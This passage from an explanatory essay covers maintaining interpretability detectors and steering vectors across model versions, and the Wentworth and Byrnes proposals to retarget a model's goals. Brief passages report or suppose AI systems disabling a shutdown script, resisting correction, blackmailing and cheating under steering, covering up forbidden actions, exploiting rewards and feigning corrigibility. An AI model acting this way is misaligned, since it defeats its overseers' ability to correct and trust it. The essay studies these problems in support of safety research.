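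Transfer between different base models is harder. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites work at Anthropic in which directions for detecting hidden harmful goals worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases. If the activation spaces differ in size, a developer would first need to translate between them. A full linear translation from 4,096 to 5,120 dimensions has about 21 million numbers, whereas a new concept vector has 5,120. The translation might be worthwhile for someone with hundreds of vectors to move, but each translated vector would still need testing.

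Some directions have close counterparts in unrelated models. The main direction along which the 275 roles differed was similar in Gemma, Qwen and Llama: the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between models. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89) but less so in Gemma (below 0.61), and the third differed more. A developer can therefore expect to find the assistant character again in a new model, but has less reason to expect the same of subtler traits.

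Finding a simple vector again usually takes little compute. A Recursive Feature Machine takes under a minute per concept, so it could find all 512 concepts again in less than nine hours. The assistant vector takes much more compute because each model has to write 1,200 answers for each of 275 roles, or 330,000 in total, and another model has to judge them.

For most concepts, then, transferring an old vector saves little computation. The labelled examples take more work to produce, but a developer can often reuse them unless the labels depend on the model. For example, a detector for lies may need statements that the model believes are false, and a more capable successor may have different beliefs.

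These transfer tests follow vectors or dictionaries through only one step, between a base model and a model trained from it. A company that kept the same vector through five rounds of training would rely on five such steps, and small losses could add up.

### A maintenance routine

Before changing a model, a developer needs to know how reliable its detectors already are. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) keeps a layer's detector only if it scores at least 0.95 on its training data. It then tests the detectors on held-out data, where they averaged 0.947 for one model and 0.966 for another, before applying the same detectors to fine-tuned versions. Without the held-out test, a detector that had always been weak could look as if fine-tuning had damaged it.

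How much to retest depends on how much has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| **New system prompt or chat format** | Error rates, thresholds and steering strength |
| **Fine-tuning on a narrow task** | All of the above, safety in every language offered, and behaviours unrelated to the task |
| **Distillation or a large round of reinforcement learning** | All of the above, the choice of layer and token, and long conversations on emotional and philosophical subjects |
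| **New base model** | Everything, starting with the labels and a new search for each concept |
| **No deliberate change** | A regular sample of recent traffic, plus new kinds of attack |

These tests cover only concepts that the developer already monitors. Model diffing searches more widely for differences between two versions of a model. Anthropic compares it to the tools that show programmers which 50 lines have changed in a million-line program. Researchers have used it to find hidden triggers and unwanted behaviours after fine-tuning.

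There is no agreed limit on how much accuracy a detector may lose before a developer should replace it. A practical approach is to train a new detector after every substantial change and compare it with the old one on the same held-out examples:

1. If the old detector ranks examples as well as before but has more false alarms or misses, choose a new threshold.
2. If the new detector is clearly better, replace the old one and check the new one for confounds.
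3. If both are worse than the original, try other layers and tokens and review the labels. The model may no longer represent the concept in a form that a linear detector can read.

"Clearly better" has to mean better by more than chance variation. If a detector catches 90 percent of 100 harmful examples, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, it is about 2 points. A drop from 90 to 86 percent is therefore weak evidence of a real change with 100 examples, but a good reason to act if there are 1,000. If a missed case could be very serious, a developer might replace the detector after an even smaller drop.

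After a model changes, the developer should first test steering with the old vector, layer and strength. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* holds the layer and strength fixed when it compares versions of a model, so that retuning cannot hide a loss of effect. The developer should compare the steered answers with unsteered answers from the new model, because its ordinary behaviour may have changed too. If the effect is weaker but the side effects are no worse, a higher strength may be enough. If the side effects have grown, the vector may no longer match the concept's direction in the model, and the developer should extract it again.

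None of this is possible without good records. For each concept, a developer should keep:

- the definition, the labelled examples and where they came from
- the formula, layer, token position, vector, threshold and steering strength
- the exact model version, system prompt and chat format
- the results for each kind of test, including failures and the number of examples
- a test set that nobody has used to train either the model or a detector

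The old weights are also worth keeping. If a reading changes unexpectedly, the developer can run the same text through the old and new models to find out whether the model or the traffic has changed.

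## From controlling single concepts to controlling a model's goals

A maintenance routine covers only the concepts a developer has listed, and the developer has to repeat it after every change to the model. Some researchers have proposed using the same tools more ambitiously, to find a model's own concept of what people want and make that concept the model's goal. If this worked, the model would plan toward that goal in situations nobody had foreseen, and developers would not need a separate control for each trait.

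The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes have put forward two versions of the proposal, both about future systems that plan more generally than a chatbot needs to.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, compares a model's planning to a search, a process that considers possible plans and picks one that serves a goal. A general-purpose search takes the goal as an input, much as a route planner takes a destination. The argument runs:

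1. A capable model forms an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends.
2. The model plans with a general-purpose search process.
3. Researchers can find both the concept and the search process inside the model.
4. They can set the goal of the search to that concept.
5. Therefore, they can make the model plan for what its user intends.

Wentworth states premises 1 and 2 as assumptions, and the steps of the method imply 3 and 4. In practice, researchers might have to build the target from several of the model's concepts, as one builds a sentence from words. They might also have to reset the goal repeatedly during training, while the search process is only partly formed.

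Writing a goal directly into a model would eliminate what researchers call the inner alignment problem. Training rewards behaviour, so a model can learn a goal that earns the same rewards in training as the intended one but leads to different behaviour later. The outer alignment problem, choosing a goal that is safe to pursue, would remain unsolved.

### Making a concept valuable

Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, starts from a person whose hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes a moon enthusiast, collects moon-themed cards, and would be horrified by a plan to blow the moon up. Byrnes proposes doing the same to an AI system whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's:

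1. The system has a world model, which holds its concepts, and a value function, which scores its thoughts according to the concepts in them.
2. It has learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language.
3. Researchers can identify the activations that stand for this concept.
4. They can edit the value function to give the concept a very high value.
5. The system chooses plans by their scores, and the concept keeps roughly the same meaning as the system learns.
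6. Therefore, the system may well favour plans that promote human flourishing.

In Byrnes's simplified account, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose a system originally values flourishing at 1 and profit at 4, and researchers change these values to 100 and 0:

| Thought | Weight on flourishing | Weight on profit | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
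| **Build a hospital** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| **Speculate in shares** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 10 |
| **Put up posters that read "human flourishing"** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 90 |

The edit ranks the hospital above the shares, as intended. But if the concept also responds strongly to the words "human flourishing", the posters rank above both.

Byrnes does not claim to know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and aims only for a future much better than the present. The plan also depends on timing. The system has to understand human flourishing before researchers can change how much it values that concept, but it must not yet be able to undermine them or disguise its thoughts.

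### Does the model have a separable planning process?

In a discussion below Wentworth's essay, one critic doubted that trained models would rely much on general search, because search takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then finding a good plan depends mostly on generating good candidates. If the model generates plans in ways that suit its old goal, changing the goal affects only which of those plans it picks.

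Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own shortcuts for a new goal. An algorithm called A*, for example, finds a route through a maze by ranking partial routes by

f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. Ignoring the walls gives a simple estimate, the straight-line distance. From (0, 0), h is 5 for an exit at (3, 4) and 10 for an exit at (6, 8), so the same rule works when the exit moves.

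Another critic pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts specialised for winning. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to replace those shortcuts and recompute its tables of solved endgames. A retargeted AI could therefore lose to rivals whose shortcuts fit their goals. Wentworth accepted that specialised shortcuts are faster but argued that such narrow systems would not be the most dangerous. Another reply was that an inefficient planner may be good enough if developers can retarget all the relevant systems.

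People seem to have something like a retargetable search. Wentworth's example is a colleague whose tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first critic asked which part of the mind sets those tasks, and what would happen if someone replaced it. Wentworth answered that only the outermost goal needs replacing, since the search can still generate smaller goals. The critic accepted this as a possible design but still expected trained systems to be more specialised.

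The experimental evidence is limited. Paper Notes' *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* summarises a study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably planned far enough ahead to choose between "a" and "an". When writing couplets, the models planned the rhyme but hardly adapted the words leading up to it. These plans cover only a word or a line. Agents also do much of their planning in written text, so any search process they have may extend over many rounds of reading and writing.

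A more basic difficulty, according to *Searching for Search*, is that researchers do not understand search clearly enough to know what to look for in a network. AI agents can already work toward very different goals given in their instructions, which suggests that some of their planning is general. But this does not show that the goal is stored in one place where a researcher could replace it.

Wentworth's fallback argument is that if general search is necessary for dangerous intelligence, a model without it may not be very dangerous. This is the weaker part of the case, because a model with a large collection of specialised habits could still do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks.

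### Does the model's concept match ours?

The main support for this premise is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any learner, so people and AI systems will tend to arrive at the same concepts. For example, predicting how a gas will warm a room requires its temperature and a few other quantities, not the position of every molecule.

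Wentworth's theory of natural latents makes this precise. Suppose two people each toss the same biased coin 10,000 times. The coin's bias has two properties:

- For someone who knows the bias, one person's results provide no further information about the other's.
- Either set of results is enough to estimate the bias, typically to within about half a percentage point.

A natural latent is a quantity with both properties. If two learners make the same predictions about the tosses and each has a natural latent, the two latents must contain the same information. If someone who knew learner A's latent were still unsure of learner B's, each set of results would still give them information about the other, because each set reveals B's latent. That would contradict the first property of A's latent.

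This argument is exact only when each set reveals the quantity perfectly, which is rare in real data. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, approximation was the biggest problem with Wentworth's earlier mathematics, and natural latents basically solved it.

The theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions from the same evidence, and that suitable latents exist. Temperature is a good candidate for such a latent, but human flourishing is a harder case because people disagree about what it includes, and no obvious set of observations corresponds to the coin tosses. Barez and colleagues also found only weak evidence that separately trained models develop the same internal representations.

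Been Kim, who helped introduce concept vectors for image classifiers, warns in *Alignment and Interpretability* against assuming that machines' concepts match ours. As an example of something outside human knowledge, she gives move 37, an unexpected move that Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. If people lack some of a model's concepts, they may misread the ones they think they recognise.

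A reader of Byrnes's essay replied that abstract concepts such as human flourishing may be fairly easy to learn from text alone. Today's language models can discuss flourishing sensibly, which supports this reply. But a model can understand a phrase without representing it in a form that researchers can isolate. Byrnes suggests recording which activations occur when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but concedes that these might represent a person saying the words rather than the concept itself. As with any other concept vector, researchers would have to study when the activations occur and what they affect.

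The concept "I am being helpful and open to correction" is hard to label because researchers need examples in which the system really has these qualities. A system that only pretends to have them would behave the same way, and researchers would find a concept of pretending instead. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. It is one reason to choose human flourishing as the target, since a system can learn about it by observing others.

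### Would the match survive strong optimisation?

A slightly wrong concept may be harmless in a detector but dangerous as a goal. A planner chooses the plan that activates the concept most strongly, so a better planner, which searches more plans, is more likely to choose a bad one that scores highest because of the error. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is worthless but activates the concept more strongly than any good plan. A system that considers ten random plans has a 0.01 percent chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers a million will almost certainly find at least one and choose it.

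*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 essay by Byrnes, describes the same danger in systems that learn from rewards. Learning can fit a system's motivations to the reward so closely that the system exploits the reward's errors, for instance by forcing people to give it positive feedback. Editing a goal into the system avoids relying on rewards to instill it. But if the system keeps learning from rewards afterwards, that goal may change.

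Wentworth agrees that the method is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since aiming one at almost the right target could be catastrophic. He suggests choosing a target for which a near miss would do less harm, such as corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction. A roughly corrigible system might let people fix the remaining errors. He adds that most rival proposals are also meant only for moderately intelligent systems.

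A system might also try to satisfy its goal by fooling itself, for example by deciding that "flourishing" means hydrogen. Byrnes expects it to reject such a plan because it would judge the plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not choose to believe that the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling. One reader replied that people fool themselves in this way all the time.

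A different problem is that useful habits could later become goals in their own right and compete with flourishing. A system that values only flourishing might neglect to recharge its batteries, so Byrnes would let it learn to value steps that have helped before. He hopes the system will keep valuing these steps less than flourishing, but gives no guarantee.

### Would it survive a change in how the model represents the world?

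Even in a system that does no planning, a concept can split into separate parts as the system learns. "Human flourishing" covers health, pleasure, friendship, freedom and much else, which usually occur together in familiar situations. A new technology might separate them, for instance by offering constant pleasure without friendship. The system's original examples would then not determine which part it should pursue. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

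Byrnes acknowledges that his plan provides no control over the outcome and that he can only hope for the best. He accepts, for example, that the system might stop people from changing themselves into something that no longer resembles its idea of a human. Wentworth wants the AI to handle such shifts competently, because otherwise the target may become incoherent, but his proposal does not explain how to achieve this.

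This is a practical concern because the findings on durability show that concept vectors can change direction after fine-tuning and even within a conversation, long before a system discovers anything that would overturn its world model. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a concept that reflects real structure should reappear in a better world model, but someone would still have to find it there and reconnect the goal to it.

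### What steering has shown and what a goal requires

Steering has changed models' topics, styles and traits, though not always reliably. Having a goal also involves choosing actions to reach an outcome and changing them if they fail. A model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge mentions the bridge in unrelated conversations. A system with the goal of getting there might hardly mention the bridge, but it would look up a bus, take a taxi if the bus didn't come, and stop once it reached the bridge.

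Anthropic's "desperate" vector came closer to controlling a model's goals, because it made blackmail and cheating more common during whole tasks. But the prompt still set the tasks, and the vector changed how the model went about them. The nearest thing to retargeting is a 2023 experiment by Alexander Turner and colleagues on a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. By editing activations that tracked the cheese, they could often draw the simulated mouse to a place they chose. Locations in a maze are visible, so they are much easier to specify as targets than "what the user intends".

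For a convincing test on a language model, researchers would change its goal internally without changing its prompt, then block the most obvious way to reach that goal. If the model found other ways and chose sensible intermediate steps, the researchers would have changed more than its topic or style. They would also need to compare its behavior with what it does when given a written instruction to pursue the same goal.

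Before replacing a model's goal, researchers need to know what the goal is, and behaviour can be misleading. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems at a computer terminal. Its instructions warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Although this looked like self-preservation, the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so searching for a survival goal to remove would have been a mistake.

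### Ambitious and practical interpretability

Both proposals need tools that can find a concept and check what a system does with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that people must be able to read models reliably before the models become very powerful. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites his prediction of an "MRI for AI" and gives a timeframe of 5 to 10 years. It also cites his estimate that even small models may contain more than a billion features, which would make this a large task.

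Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deception. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him on the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says models are too complicated and messy for researchers to give the robust guarantees some people want, but he still considers partial understanding useful.

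The two positions are partly compatible, since Amodei could be right about what people need and Nanda about what they are likely to get. If both are right, developers will have to manage powerful models without reliable readings of their goals, and they will lack the tools that retargeting requires.

In December 2025 Nanda's team responded with a plan to choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress with proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for problems with future ones. For hidden goals, one such task is to train a goal into a model and have researchers who don't know the goal try to find it. Smith and colleagues recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and giving an exploratory idea a fixed period to show promise. They aim for two weeks themselves but say the best length varies. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*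 (Nanda, 2025) uses the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness as the main example.

Smith and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that models can be completely reverse engineered. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models can compensate when a researcher disables one component, which makes it hard to tell what that component did. Agents complicate the task further because they take long chains of actions and use tools. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that such ambitious work could succeed with more time, and they call it one bet among several.

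The team acknowledges that success on a proxy task can be misleading. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that practical work ends up competing with simpler methods that use only text. Projects then survive if they beat those methods, whether or not they produce any understanding.

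A reader who replied to Smith and colleagues objected more broadly that researchers who demand a clear payoff within ten years may miss their field's most important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The reader thought much of AI safety seemed to have given up on solving alignment. Others answered that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these can reduce the risk substantially even if nothing "solves" the problem.

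Tools that can read only part of a model's activations also suit some safety methods better than others. One of Wentworth's critics gave the example of debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A debater could point out that its opponent's activations concern making pathogens, even if nobody can read the rest. Partial readings are of little use for retargeting, which requires both the right concept and the right search process.

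In December 2026 Anthropic's team announced a similar change of priorities. Lindsey gives two urgent reasons. First, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors need to read their activations. Second, some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

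These decisions mean that two of the best-equipped groups are no longer mainly trying to build the complete picture that would make retargeting easiest. The decisions do not refute either proposal, since neither team tested retargeting and found that it failed. Wentworth has kept the original aim, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* still proposes to understand abstraction first, then look for a good target among an AI's concepts and retarget the search. Work on the theory continues, and the update predicts that human understanding will remain the main bottleneck even if AI systems take over some of the research.

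### Who chooses the concepts, and who may change them

Each possible target gives authority to different people. If a model aims at what its user intends, the user decides, whereas if it aims at corrigibility, the people entitled to correct it do. If it aims at human flourishing, much depends on who chose the examples. Wentworth guesses that a user's intention will be easier to express in a model's concepts than human values, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good target.

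Byrnes treats the choice of goal as an open question. He considered "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, but found it too abstract for a system to recognise in real situations. He is also slightly sceptical that an obedient helper is the right aim.

Companies currently make many of these choices. Anthropic says on its *Alignment* page that its alignment team works to develop and implement the "ideal persona" for Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes taking a job there to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. These choices shape what a very large number of people hear from a model, though few of those people have any say in them.

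As Carlsmith recounts, the economist Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI risk of treating AIs as alien and seeking too much control over the values that will shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. A successful method for setting a model's goals would make the criticism more pressing, because one generation or company could use it to lock in values that later people might reject.

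A system's goal partly determines whether anyone could change it later. Byrnes expects a system to use its current values to judge even a plan to change its own beliefs. If it judged changes to its goal the same way, it might resist its developers' attempts to correct a mistake. Corrigibility is meant to prevent this, but it leaves open whose corrections the system should accept. Anyone who obtained the weights and knew how to retarget the system could choose a new goal without asking the people who set the old one.
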